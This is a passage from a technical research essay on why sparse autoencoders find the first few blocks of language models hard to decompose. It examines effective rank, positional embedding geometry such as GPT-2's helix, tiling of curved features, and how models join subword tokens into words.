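Low rank doesn't guarantee a sparse code either. Gaussian vectors confined to 20 directions have an effective rank of 20. Reconstructing each one exactly takes 20 active latents, compared with one for each of the tokens whose effective rank is 767.

The bottom row of the table also shows why a moderately good SAE score at an L0 of 64 is not in itself evidence of sparse structure. With that many active latents, the bound allows a wide dictionary to explain up to 79% of pure noise.

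Real tokens are not equally common, and this alone can change the rank a great deal. For a table of V random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, the average squared cosine between two rows is 1/768. Ignoring the mean, the participation ratio is then about

1/(S + (1 − S)/768), where S is the sum of the squared token frequencies

For GPT-2's vocabulary size, this gives an effective rank of about 756 if all tokens are equally common and about 72 if they follow Zipf's law. The embedding table is the same in both cases, and a sparse code can reconstruct it perfectly with one active latent per token (an L0 of 1). The effective rank of the embeddings therefore depends partly on token frequency.

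The geometric explanation needs an extra premise, which I'll call the Gaussian premise: that within their many directions, early activations are no easier to code sparsely than Gaussian vectors with the same covariance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) illustrates how much work this kind of assumption can do. Its theoretical model of an activation is

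h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is one stable direction and g is Gaussian variation spread evenly over k − 1 others. Each coordinate of the variation has a typical size of b/√(k − 1). With 100 such directions that is 0.1b, and a latent with a threshold of 0.3b would almost never activate. But suppose that g instead puts its whole length on one of the 100 directions, chosen at random and with a random sign. The covariance is unchanged, and the one non-zero coordinate now has size b, well above the threshold.

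### Rank in the first few blocks

Skean and colleagues measured the entropy of the activations within single texts at every layer of several models. In Pythia-410M, entropy dips sharply in the middle layers, and among Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dip is deeper in larger models. BERT, which processes text in both directions, keeps high entropy throughout, and Mamba, which is not a transformer, has a flatter curve. When the researchers replaced tokens with random ones, entropy rose mainly in the first few layers of Pythia-410M, which is consistent with early rank largely reflecting the variety of the input tokens.

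These are curves in plots, without values for the first layers. Delisle and Tan allow a more concrete estimate for Pythia-160M because they give the share of the variance in each of the two largest components at each depth, using centred activations. No later component can hold more than the second, which bounds the participation ratio. The ratio is lowest if the remaining variance sits in as few directions as possible and highest if all the remaining directions share it equally.

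| Blocks run | Share of largest component (PC1) | Participation ratio | Participation ratio without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 22–180 | 21–300 |
| 1 | 9.8% | 21–81 | 21–290 |
| 2 | 21.0% | 12–21 | 17–220 |
| 3 | 59.4% | 2.8 | 16–200 |
| 4 | 92.7% | 1.2 | 9–75 |

The participation ratio falls from at least 22 at the embedding to 1.2 after four blocks, mostly because massive activations concentrate the variance in a single direction, PC1. Without PC1, the ratio after four blocks is still at least 9. The rest of the spectrum probably narrows too, since the second component's share of the variance outside PC1 rises from 4.7% to 11.1%, but the bounds overlap too much to say how far.

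Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one very long vector is enough to produce such a collapse. Let M be the squared length of a text's first token vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and α a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the others align with the first. The largest singular value σ₁ of the uncentred activations then satisfies

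σ₁² ≥ M + α·R

In the earlier example of one activation of length 100 among 99 of length 1, the effective rank is about 1.1 even if all of them are at right angles to each other. Without the long one, the effective rank is 99, so the ordinary tokens haven't been compressed at all.

Experiments support this account. In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that entropy drops at the layer where the first token's vector becomes extremely long, typically between layers 0 and 5. When they removed the first MLP's contribution to that token in Llama 3 8B, entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The paper gives these values in bits but labels its plots as normalised entropy, so they are hard to convert into a number of directions. Some models, including Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, build up their massive activations in several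 stages, and removing one stage restored only part of the entropy.

Leaving out the first position has a similar effect on measurements of GPT-2. PC1's share of the variance in Delisle and Tan's data implies that the participation ratio in the middle of the model is at most 1.07 with all positions included and at least 26 without the first.

Other measurements are harder to compare. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained new models of GPT-2 small's size and found participation ratios of roughly ten in the middle and seventy or more at the last layer. *DOTResize* reports that Mistral-7B has a much lower effective rank than Llama-3.1-8B in many early layers, although both have 4,096 dimensions. It uses the 99% threshold, so a massive direction in Mistral could alone produce this difference. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measures the sublayers of Pythia-2.8B and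 Qwen2.5-7B separately. At the layer where compression is strongest, attention raised effective rank by an average of 5.4% and the MLP lowered it by 6.6%. These measurements don't cover the first block, but if attention also raises rank there, that would fit the idea that it adds directions from other tokens.

Intrinsic dimension may not even be well defined at the embedding. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports statistical tests that reject a manifold, a smooth surface whose dimension is the same everywhere, as a model of token embeddings. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with the later contextual layers, where its estimates suggest a low-dimensional manifold. Intrinsic dimension before the first block may therefore be too poorly defined to compare with intrinsic dimension after it.

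The available comparisons of rank and reconstruction don't support the geometric explanation. Variance in Pythia-160M is most widely spread at the embedding, which is the easiest point to reconstruct in GPT-2. Reconstruction error in GPT-2 then rises over the same early blocks where PC1 comes to dominate the variance in Pythia. The comparison is loose because these are different models, but if high rank made activations hard to reconstruct, error should be highest at the embedding and fall over those blocks.

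### Are early activations like Gaussian noise?

The most direct evidence about the embedding comes from *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, in which Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) applied sparse coding to the token embeddings of BERT, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and TinyStories models. They estimated the number of active features by dividing the final training loss by the product of the sparsity penalty λ and the average size of the largest coefficient. On artificial data with a known number of active features, this estimate was accurate up to about 20 and then levelled off. The estimates for all the embeddings were within the accurate range and far below those for Gaussian vectors.

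Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for this result. Every vocabulary entry counted once, however common the token, and the dictionary had only eight latents per dimension. For GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions that is 6,144 latents, enough to give 12% of the vocabulary one latent each. The recovered directions also look meaningful. GPT-2's embedding of "season" split into directions for television and radio shows, seasons of the year, and lengths of time.

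Deng and colleagues' Gaussian control is weak because it had equal variance in every direction, unlike real embeddings. Gaussian vectors with most of their variance in a few directions would also look sparser than this control, so the embeddings' covariance could explain some of the gap. Their results across depth still fit poorly with the geometric explanation. In four small BERT models, the embedding was generally the sparsest layer, and sparsity decreased over the following layers before rising again near the end.

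Comparing SAEs with principal components accounts more fully for the covariance. Delisle and Tan gave each method 64 coefficients to reconstruct the variance outside PC1. One PCA baseline always used the 64 components after PC1, and the other chose the 64 largest coefficients for each token. The table shows the percentage of this variance that each method left unexplained at the middle layer.

| Model | Fixed components | Components chosen per token | SAE |
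|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.5% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.0% | 52.8% | 22.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 58.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.5% | 47.2% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52.3% | 42.6% | 20.7% |

The SAEs easily outperform the per-token baseline, but they also have four times as many directions to choose from, which would help even on noise. For Gaussian vectors with equal variance in 768 dimensions, keeping the 64 largest coordinates leaves about 61% of the variance unexplained. By the counting argument, a dictionary of 3,072 directions could conceivably reduce that to just over 30%. GPT-2's SAE improves on the baseline by a larger factor, which is encouraging, but the comparison is inexact because real activations don't have equal variance in every direction.

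Whitening offers a different kind of test, because it raises the rank on purpose. It rotates centred activations onto their principal components and rescales each component to a variance of 1:

z = D^(−1/2)·Eᵀ·(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean, the columns of E are the components, and D contains their variances. The whitened vector z has full effective rank. But if x − μ is a sum of a few directions dᵢ, then z is a sum of the same number of transformed directions with the same coefficients. Whitening can therefore raise the effective rank to its maximum without making an exact sparse code any less sparse.

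Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs with and without whitening on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With whitening, average explained variance fell from 81.3% to 77.2% for L1 SAEs and from 83.7% to 79.4% for TopK SAEs, while accuracy at detecting known concepts with a single latent rose by about five percentage points for both types. If high rank by itself prevented sparse coding, one would expect explained variance to fall much further. However, they measured reconstruction error after undoing the whitening, so directions with large original variance still counted most. They suggest that explained variance may have fallen because the SAEs used latents on directions that contain only noise.

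Delisle and Tan's whitening experiments, also at middle layers, are a weaker test of rank than they look. Whitening barely changed the error outside PC1 in GPT-2, from 13.7% to 13.4%, and reduced it from 32.3% to 19.6% in Qwen-2.5-7B. But before rescaling, Delisle and Tan added a constant equal to 0.01% of PC1's variance to every variance. In GPT-2 this constant is about twice the average variance of the other directions, so the result was far from fully whitened. In Qwen-2.5-7B the procedure mainly shrank PC1, and removing PC1 altogether worked almost as well.

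A proper test of the Gaussian premise needs artificial data with the same covariance as the real activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead matches the covariance of the SAE's frozen random directions, and it trains on real activations from middle and later layers. Heap and colleagues compared real vectors with matched Gaussian noise, but the vectors were GloVe word embeddings. The missing experiment is to estimate the mean and covariance at the embedding output and after each of the first few blocks, draw Gaussian vectors to match, and train identical SAEs on the real and artificial data. Similar errors at the same L0 would support the Gaussian premise at that layer, while a much lower error on the real activations would count against it, whatever their effective rank.

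## Positional structure in the first layers

In GPT-2, an SAE at the embedding output handles position with about fifty latents and fails badly only at positions missing from its training data. Position might be expected to cause more trouble in the earliest layers, because sparse coding works best when most features are absent from most tokens, and GPT-2 adds a position vector to every token embedding. Neighbouring positions also have similar vectors, so there is no obvious set of separate features for latents to match.

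### The shape of GPT-2's position table

*GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, by Yedidia, applies principal component analysis to the 1,024 rows of the positional embedding table. In GPT-2 small, three components account for about 90% of the variance, and in those three dimensions the rows trace a helix from the first position to the last. The same shape appears in eight of the nine GPT-2 models Yedidia plotted, while the curve for the ninth, GPT-2 XL, only slightly resembles a helix.

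The first row is an outlier, and Yedidia left it out. The last row is also an outlier, for unknown reasons. In OpenAI's models, roughly the first hundred positions are also spaced more widely than the rest and seem to lie partly in other dimensions. Without those rows, three dimensions fit the remaining 924 substantially better.

Gibson (2025) adds that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first hundred positions. This makes the vectors hard for an SAE to represent, because a single latent can track a quantity that changes a vector's length, but these vectors mostly change direction.

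However, position interferes little with token identity. In response to a reader's question, Yedidia plotted the token embeddings in the same space and found that they lie mostly outside the three position dimensions. The dot product between a token's latent and the embedding output should therefore be nearly the same wherever the token appears in the text.

### Counting the latents

The embedding output for token t at position n is e_t + p_n, and a dictionary can describe this sum in several ways.

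| Code | Latents | L0 | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each pair of token and position | 51,463,168 | 1 | everything |
| One for each token and one for each position | 51,281 | 2 | everything |
| One for each token and two opposite latents for each of three position dimensions | 50,263 | 4 | all of the token vector, about 90% of the variance in position |

The first code is impractically large, but the L1 penalty favors it, just as it favors a single latent for "walked" over separate ones for the word and its tense. Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that, given unlimited width, an L1 dictionary can always reach its optimum with one latent for each data point. An SAE that keeps token and position separate may therefore do so partly because it is too narrow to have a latent for each combination.

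The third code uses dense latents, each active at about half of all positions. Between that and one latent per position lies tiling, in which each latent covers a short stretch of the curve and overlaps with its neighbours. A circle shows what an SAE gains by tiling. Place m latents evenly around a circle of radius R, centred on the decoder's constant. With only the nearest latent active, the average share of the squared length left unexplained is

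1/2 − sin(2π/m)/(4π/m)

The two nearest latents together reconstruct the data exactly, but their activations can sum to as much as R/cos(π/m), compared with R for a single latent pointing straight at the data.

| Latents on the circle | Unexplained with one active | Largest extra L1 cost with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 41% |
| 8 | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| 16 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 32 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

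The dense solution uses four latents in two opposite pairs. A TopK SAE that can spare two active latents does as well with these four as with thirty-two. For an L1 SAE, each added latent lowers the loss, though the reductions soon become tiny.

Dorrell derives a more general rule that, if the L1 penalty is small, the narrowest dictionary that reaches the optimum needs one latent for each ray that starts at the decoder's constant and contains data. A quantity that varies along a straight line occupies at most two rays, so two opposite latents are enough however many values it takes. One is enough if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time. On a circle around the constant, every point has its own ray, so no particular number of latents is natural for the curve. The number an SAE learns then depends on its width and sparsity penalty as well as the model.

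### Fifty latents for 128 positions

Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, examined Bloom's SAE for GPT-2's embedding output. This SAE is unusually convenient to study because every possible input is the sum of one token embedding and one position embedding, so all of them can be computed. They averaged each latent's activation over all tokens at each position and took the highest average as its positional score. The scores fell off quickly, and only about 50 of the 24,576 latents were positional.

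Bloom trained this SAE on texts of 128 tokens, so there is about one positional latent for every two and a half positions. Most cover a range of positions. Chughtai and Lau report that the first few positions have latents of their own, sometimes several each. This fits the wide spacing between the first positions on Yedidia's helix. They also found no overlap between the positional latents and the token latents.

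The SAE has therefore learned a tiling solution, which uses very little of its width, since the positional latents make up 0.2% of the dictionary. The effect on sparsity could be larger. If two or three positional latents are active at a time, they account for between a sixth and a quarter of the roughly 12 latents active on an average token.

This SAE leaves only 0.85% of the variance unexplained, so position can account for at most that much reconstruction error. If position made GPT-2's activations hard to decompose, the effect should be clearest at the embedding output, where nothing else depends on the surrounding text.

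The dictionary obscures the helical shape of the positional structure, because even a complete list of accurate descriptions of single latents, such as "active around positions 20 to 25", would not mention it. Chughtai and Lau raise this objection to their own results. They argue that the arrangement of the directions matters and that displaying the decoder matrix doesn't explain it. In terms of the two meanings of resistance in the first section, position in GPT-2 is easy to reconstruct but only partly intelligible from single latents.

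### Beyond the training length

Bloom trained the SAEs on texts of 128 tokens, an eighth of the length GPT-2 accepts. When researchers ran them on full-length web text, the SAEs behaved normally up to position 128, after which both error and L0 rose steeply. The SAE at the embedding output failed almost immediately after that position, while one at the end of the model worked until about position 200. The degradation was generally much worse in the first few layers than in later ones.

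At the embedding, the cause is fairly clear. The SAE has no latents for position vectors 128 to 1,023, and Chughtai and Lau found that latents for early positions become active again late in the text, as if the token were near the beginning. The helix may contribute to this, since a later turn can point in nearly the same direction as an earlier one. Token latents also become noisy. For example, one that should respond to arrows such as "->" also responds to the fragment "leep" late in a text. Together, the missing position vector and the spurious latents make the error considerably larger than for a random vector of similar length.

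This explanation is less convincing for later layers. GPT-2's activations are about ten times smaller at the embedding than at any later layer, so the original position vector is only a small part of what an SAE on a later layer has to reconstruct. These SAEs might fail because the first blocks write new positional information into the residual stream, or because the SAEs' encoders can't separate latents properly on any unfamiliar input. Nobody seems to have tested these possibilities against each other.

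In either case, the failure reflects a gap in the training data more than a limit of sparse coding. Chughtai and Lau suspect that a little more training on longer texts would fix the embedding SAE. Still, Bloom's good scores for the early layers apply only to texts that use an eighth of GPT-2's positions.

### A layer 8 dictionary on other layers

Applying an SAE to a different layer also gives it unfamiliar input. Dorrell applied Bloom's SAE for the residual stream after eight blocks, unchanged, to the stream at five other depths. The test used 512 web texts of 128 tokens each, excluding the first position.

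Besides the error, Dorrell counted violations of a rule that any optimal L1 dictionary must obey: no latent is active only when another one is. If one latent represents dogs and another labradors, for example, the second is never active without the first. Training can lower the loss by turning them into separate categories, such as labradors and all other dogs. A pair that breaks the rule is therefore a sign that the dictionary doesn't suit the data.

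| Blocks run | Variance unexplained by the layer 8 SAE | Pairs that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

(The 14% at the SAE's own layer is about twice what Bloom reports for the neighbouring layers. Excluding the first position, with its massive activation, probably accounts for much of the difference.)

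Many of the violations involve token position. After six blocks, 18 of the 22 pairs include latent 16021. At its home layer, this latent is active on 6–38% of tokens in the first 40 positions and on almost none later. Two blocks earlier, it is active on every token in those 40 positions, so its active tokens automatically include those of any other latent that responds only near the start of a text. After four blocks, latent 4760 shows a similar change later in the text, from being active on 9–22% of late tokens at its home layer to being active on 99–100% of all tokens beyond position 40.

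A shift in the average activation between layers could also switch on a latent, because the encoder compares a linear function of the activation with a fixed threshold. This may happen after ten blocks, where latent 5402 goes from being active on at most 3% of tokens to at least 84% at every position. Such a shift can't fully explain the earlier depths, where the latents saturate in one part of the text. After four and six blocks, the activations must already contain some positional information along those latents' directions. By layer 8, position alone no longer activates the same latents.

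The 77% reflects how poorly a dictionary trained at layer 8 fits layer 4, not how difficult layer 4 is to decompose. Bloom's SAE trained on the stream after four blocks leaves only 4.23% of the variance unexplained. The two figures come from different test data, but the gap is far too large for that to matter much. Dorrell didn't test the stream before the fourth block, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about the first three blocks.

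### Curves that the model computes

Models also construct their own positional curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. This count depends on the lengths of the preceding tokens and the location of the last line break, so the model can't look it up in a table of positions.

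Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers. In the model's first two layers, they found ten latents that respond to different ranges of the character count. For instance, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises.

They also averaged the layer 2 residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance in these averages. The averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. The ten latents reproduce this curve well with two or three active at a time, apart from slight kinks near each latent's direction.

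The curve affects the model's predictions. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the character count subspace at an early layer, predictions got substantially worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another, only within this six-dimensional subspace, changed where the model broke the line.

Each latent in this family covers about 15 counts on average, compared with two and a half positions per latent in GPT-2. Noise in the model's count is a plausible reason for the difference. Classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count from the stream were typically off by about five characters, so latents that each covered fewer counts would mostly describe the model's counting errors. GPT-2 looks up its position vectors in a table, so they don't contain this noise.

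Character counts also show that a good linear fit doesn't rule out a curve. A linear probe, a regression that predicts the count from the stream after layer 1, has an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't establish that the model stores the count along a straight line, which a single latent could represent.

In Gemma 2 2B, dense latents also track position. Sun and colleagues compared the residual stream's projection onto each latent's direction with the distance from the start of the text, the last line break and the last full stop. They counted a latent as position-tracking if the absolute rank correlation was above 0.4. Latents that track position within the sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while those that track position within the whole text occur throughout the model. The paragraph latents don't respond to extra line breaks inserted for formatting, so they seem to track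 real paragraphs.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, as Dorrell's result for quantities on a straight line predicts. Each pair adds at most about one to L0. Sun and colleagues found that latents active on more than 20% of tokens span much the same subspace in layers 0 to 4, and a different one in layers 10 to 22. The subspace in layers 0 to 4 contains more than position, and many of the moderately dense latents in those layers respond to parts of speech.

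### Capturing, tiling and diluting a curve

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) asked which of these solutions SAEs generally learn for curved features. In what they call capture, the same small group of latents is active at every point on the curve and spans the subspace that contains it. In tiling, different latents cover different regions of the curve. They also describe dilution, in which many redundant latents with overlapping ranges are active at once.

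They prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. If the curve lies in k dimensions, a group of k latents must span them, the reconstruction must be accurate, and the cosine μ between any two latents in the dictionary must satisfy

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

For the three main dimensions of GPT-2's helix, the limit is 1/5. Neither of the solutions that SAEs adopt for position would satisfy it under the usual definition, which ignores the sign of the cosine. Opposite pairs have a cosine close to −1, and latents for neighbouring stretches of a curve point in similar directions. The theorem therefore describes an ideal that existing dictionaries do not closely match.

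Bhalla and colleagues then trained TopK SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 shapes, including helices, circles and spheres. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, they broke the shapes into unrelated pieces, and with more, they showed dilution. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers examined features such as years, temperatures and days of the week, using SAEs of five designs with 64 to 256 active latents. The reconstruction of each curve kept improving until they had included many more latents than the curve has dimensions, which they classify as dilution. For the year feature, most SAEs learned some latents for the final digit, active once a decade, and others for the decade itself.

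These activations come from layer 19 of 32, so they can't show what happens in the first few blocks. The artificial data do suggest a risk in those blocks. If a suite uses the same L0 at every layer, early SAEs may have more active latents than necessary, and the extra latents could encode position redundantly.

Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that curved features make dictionaries unstable, because many different tilings describe the same curve equally well. This could help explain why Delisle and Tan found that only 30% of latents at layer 3 of Pythia-1.4B had a close match in a second training run. But position alone is unlikely to explain the other 70%. If Pythia's SAE has roughly as many positional latents as GPT-2's, it has far too few to account for them.

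### Do rotary models differ?

If position makes the embedding hard for SAEs to reconstruct, then at equal width and L0, GPT-2's embedding should be harder to reconstruct than a rotary model's embedding, which contains no position vector. This difference should shrink after the first block, once attention has given the rotary model access to position too.

No published suite tests this prediction, because only Bloom's has a score for a language model's embedding output. One could make the comparison inside GPT-2 by subtracting p_n from each embedding output and training an identical SAE on the result, which is the bare token embedding that a rotary model would have. The improvement would be at most 0.85% of the variance within the training length, although L0 might also fall.

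Chughtai and Lau remark that SAEs trained on Pythia, a model family with rotary position embeddings, don't seem to break down in the same way on texts longer than the training length. This is weak support, since they give no figures and don't name a layer, but it is what one would expect if unseen position vectors cause the failure.

Lieberum and colleagues report that in Gemma 2, also a rotary family, SAE error rises rapidly over the first few tokens. For attention outputs, it is nearly flat from about the hundredth token. For MLP outputs, it peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly, and for the residual stream it levels off more slowly. Curves for other layers look similar. Error is probably low at the start because the model has little context to add to the first tokens. The pattern does not fit the explanation that SAEs run out of ways to represent position, since error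 should then keep growing along the text.

The contrast between families becomes less clear once the blocks start to run. Gemma's early layers, for example, contain directions that track position. A simple mechanism could produce such a direction in the first block. If a head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, the start marker contributes 1/n of its value vector, so the size of that contribution indicates the token's position. This signal varies along a single line, so one latent could represent it. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies the line-break analysis to GPT-2 and four rotary families (Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen). This range of models is suitable for comparing positional geometry, but the analysis concerns where the models represent the count, not reconstruction error.

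Delta loss jumps near the third block both in GPT-2, which adds position vectors, and in Qwen3-1.7B, which doesn't. This is evidence against position vectors as a general cause of the difficulty in decomposing early layers. If the two jumps have the same cause, it must be something that both models compute in their first blocks, such as massive activations or the joining of subwords into words.

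## How subwords become words and what that does to sparsity

Tokenizers split many words into pieces, and a language model has to combine the pieces before it can use the words. It does this mostly in the first few blocks, which may explain the jump in delta loss near the third block. Combining the pieces could make activations harder for an SAE to decompose because it replaces a limited set of tokens with a much larger set of words and phrases.

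### From "Libert" and "arian" to one word

In a model that Anthropic studied in 2022, the tokenizer split "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian". The embedding of "arian" is the same in every word that ends with that token, so it doesn't identify "Libertarian". The model can't attend to later tokens, so it has to assemble the word at "arian".

First, an attention head at "arian" attends strongly to "Libert" and adds a transformed copy of its content to the residual stream. An MLP can then respond to the combination. Suppose one of its units receives an input of 1 from the copied "Libert" content and 1 from "arian", and outputs whatever exceeds 1.5. The unit outputs 0 for either piece alone and 0.5 for both together. The MLP multiplies this output by a direction that can represent the whole word.

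Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced the idea of detokenization in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), after struggling to understand the first MLP of any model. They changed the MLP's activation function so that large values suppress small ones, which raised the share of units that a person could quickly explain from 35% to 60%. Many early-layer units mapped raw tokens to meanings, and some handled words made of several tokens. "Libertarian" was one of these words, according to Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025).

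Two later studies generalised the idea. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and others trained classifiers on MLP activations to recognise particular sequences of tokens, and found units for compound words. In 2024, Sheridan Feucht and others found that in the early layers, the last token of a multi-token word or name loses information about the tokens before it, while a single-token word keeps that information. They took this as a sign that models have an implicit vocabulary larger than the tokenizer's.

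### An inner lexicon

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether Llama 2 7B treats a sequence of pieces as a word. They took 10,000 words that the tokenizer splits and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping first pieces first and last pieces last. They then used a simple classifier to distinguish words from nonwords by the activation at the last piece. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose from layer 2 to layer 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. At the second-to-last piece, accuracy reached only 61%, so the model seems to detect complete words and not just familiar sequences.

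Next, they took the activation at the last piece of a multi-token word and inserted it as a single input vector into a prompt asking the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced all the pieces in the right order 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

The MLPs are essential to this process. Kaplan and colleagues split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for MLP outputs that resembled the embedding of the intact word. When they removed these outputs, which came from only about 5% of the layers, the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little effect.

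Attention contributes earlier. In 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first token in the first two or three layers and up to 90% less after that. Single-token words attended less to the preceding token at first and more later.

### How a head finds the right piece

Kamoda and colleagues looked for the start of this process in the weights of GPT-2 small, without running the model on any text. GPT-2 adds token and position vectors before the first block, so the score that decides how much position i attends to position j splits into six terms:

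score = token–token + position–position + position–token + token–position + token j alone + position j alone

The token–token term is

(eᵢ·W·eⱼ)/(σᵢ·σⱼ)

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the two token embeddings, W combines the head's query and key matrices, and the σ's come from the rescaling before attention. This term can be calculated for every pair in the vocabulary. In head 7, the preceding token with the highest value for "iens" is " sap", as in "sapiens", and the second is "Al", as in "Aliens". For " Jackson", the highest values go to " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

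For each head, Kamoda and colleagues measured how well the term picks out token pairs common in web text, using AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Head 7 scored 0.88, and three others scored between 0.73 and 0.81. Some heads scored below chance, including one that mainly attends to copies of the same token. The terms that depend only on position favor nearby tokens, so the head attends to tokens that are both close and related.

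This accounts for only part of detokenization, as Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge. The same preference for nearby tokens applies to single-token words, which have nothing to join, and the analysis doesn't explain how the model turns it off for them. The analysis also covers only the first attention sublayer and doesn't measure how much that sublayer contributes to the finished word.

### Separating attention from the MLP

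Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured these contributions directly, mainly in Llama 2 7B. They artificially split 8,933 words that the tokenizer leaves whole, to compare each split word with the intact one. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity, near the end of the model, between the activation at the split word's last piece and the activation of the intact word.

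Canonicity predicts how the model behaves. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token matched its most likely next token after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. The model treats "advanced" like the intact word when it is split into "ad" and "vanced", but not when it is split into "advance" and "d". After the second split, the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

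Busigin and Pinter then paired a successful split with a failed one that shares a piece with it:

- "po" + "or" succeeds (0.91) and "err" + "or" fails (0.48). The last piece is the same, so only information that attention brings from the first piece can explain the difference.
- "fo" + "lder" succeeds (0.94) and "fo" + "od" fails (0.51). The first piece is the same, so attention brings nearly the same information, and the difference must come from how later components process the last piece.

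They had more than 6,000 pairs of each kind. For each pair, they copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. If the model now represents "poor" at the end of "error", the component must carry information that identifies "poor".

For pairs with the same last piece, copying the attention output of Layer 1 (the second block, since Busigin and Pinter count from zero) closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. For pairs with the same first piece, copying this attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the same block's MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore supplies information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current piece.

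The effect is mostly specific to joining subwords into words. Copying the same attention output between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Three of the block's 32 heads account for much of the effect, together closing 39% of the gap. Their output to the residual stream points only slightly towards the embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine of 0.053.

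Setting the MLP's output in Layer 1 to zero lowered average canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Canonicity rose smoothly as the output was gradually restored, which Busigin and Pinter take as evidence against a discrete lookup, the kind of retrieval that Kaplan and colleagues describe. I don't think this follows, because scaling a vector after the MLP has produced it would probably have a gradual effect even if the MLP had retrieved it by lookup. Scaling the MLP's input would be a better test.

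Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble. When two inputs differ only in the word's first piece, copying the whole residual stream at the last piece closes 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-piece words and by Layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle pieces pass information along, and corrupting all of them at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and up to 21% in five-piece words.

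### Depth in twelve models

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour between attention and MLPs in twelve models. How many layers it takes depends on how the model encodes position. The table shows the first layer, counting from zero, at which copying the stream closes at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Blocks | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
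| GPT-J-6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | rotary | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-1B | rotary | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
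| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter summarise the range as 1 to 5 layers for rotary models and 5 to 10 for models with learned position vectors. For two-piece words, the rotary models in the table need only 1 to 3. BLOOM falls in between. It uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

Rotary encoding lets a head find the previous token from relative distance alone. Busigin and Pinter suggest that models with learned position vectors must first work out relative positions from absolute ones, but they haven't tested this. No other property they compared separates the rotary models from those with learned vectors. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and training data, although GPT-J is more than four times as large. However, Busigin and Pinter compared existing models and did not run an experiment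 that changes only the position encoding.

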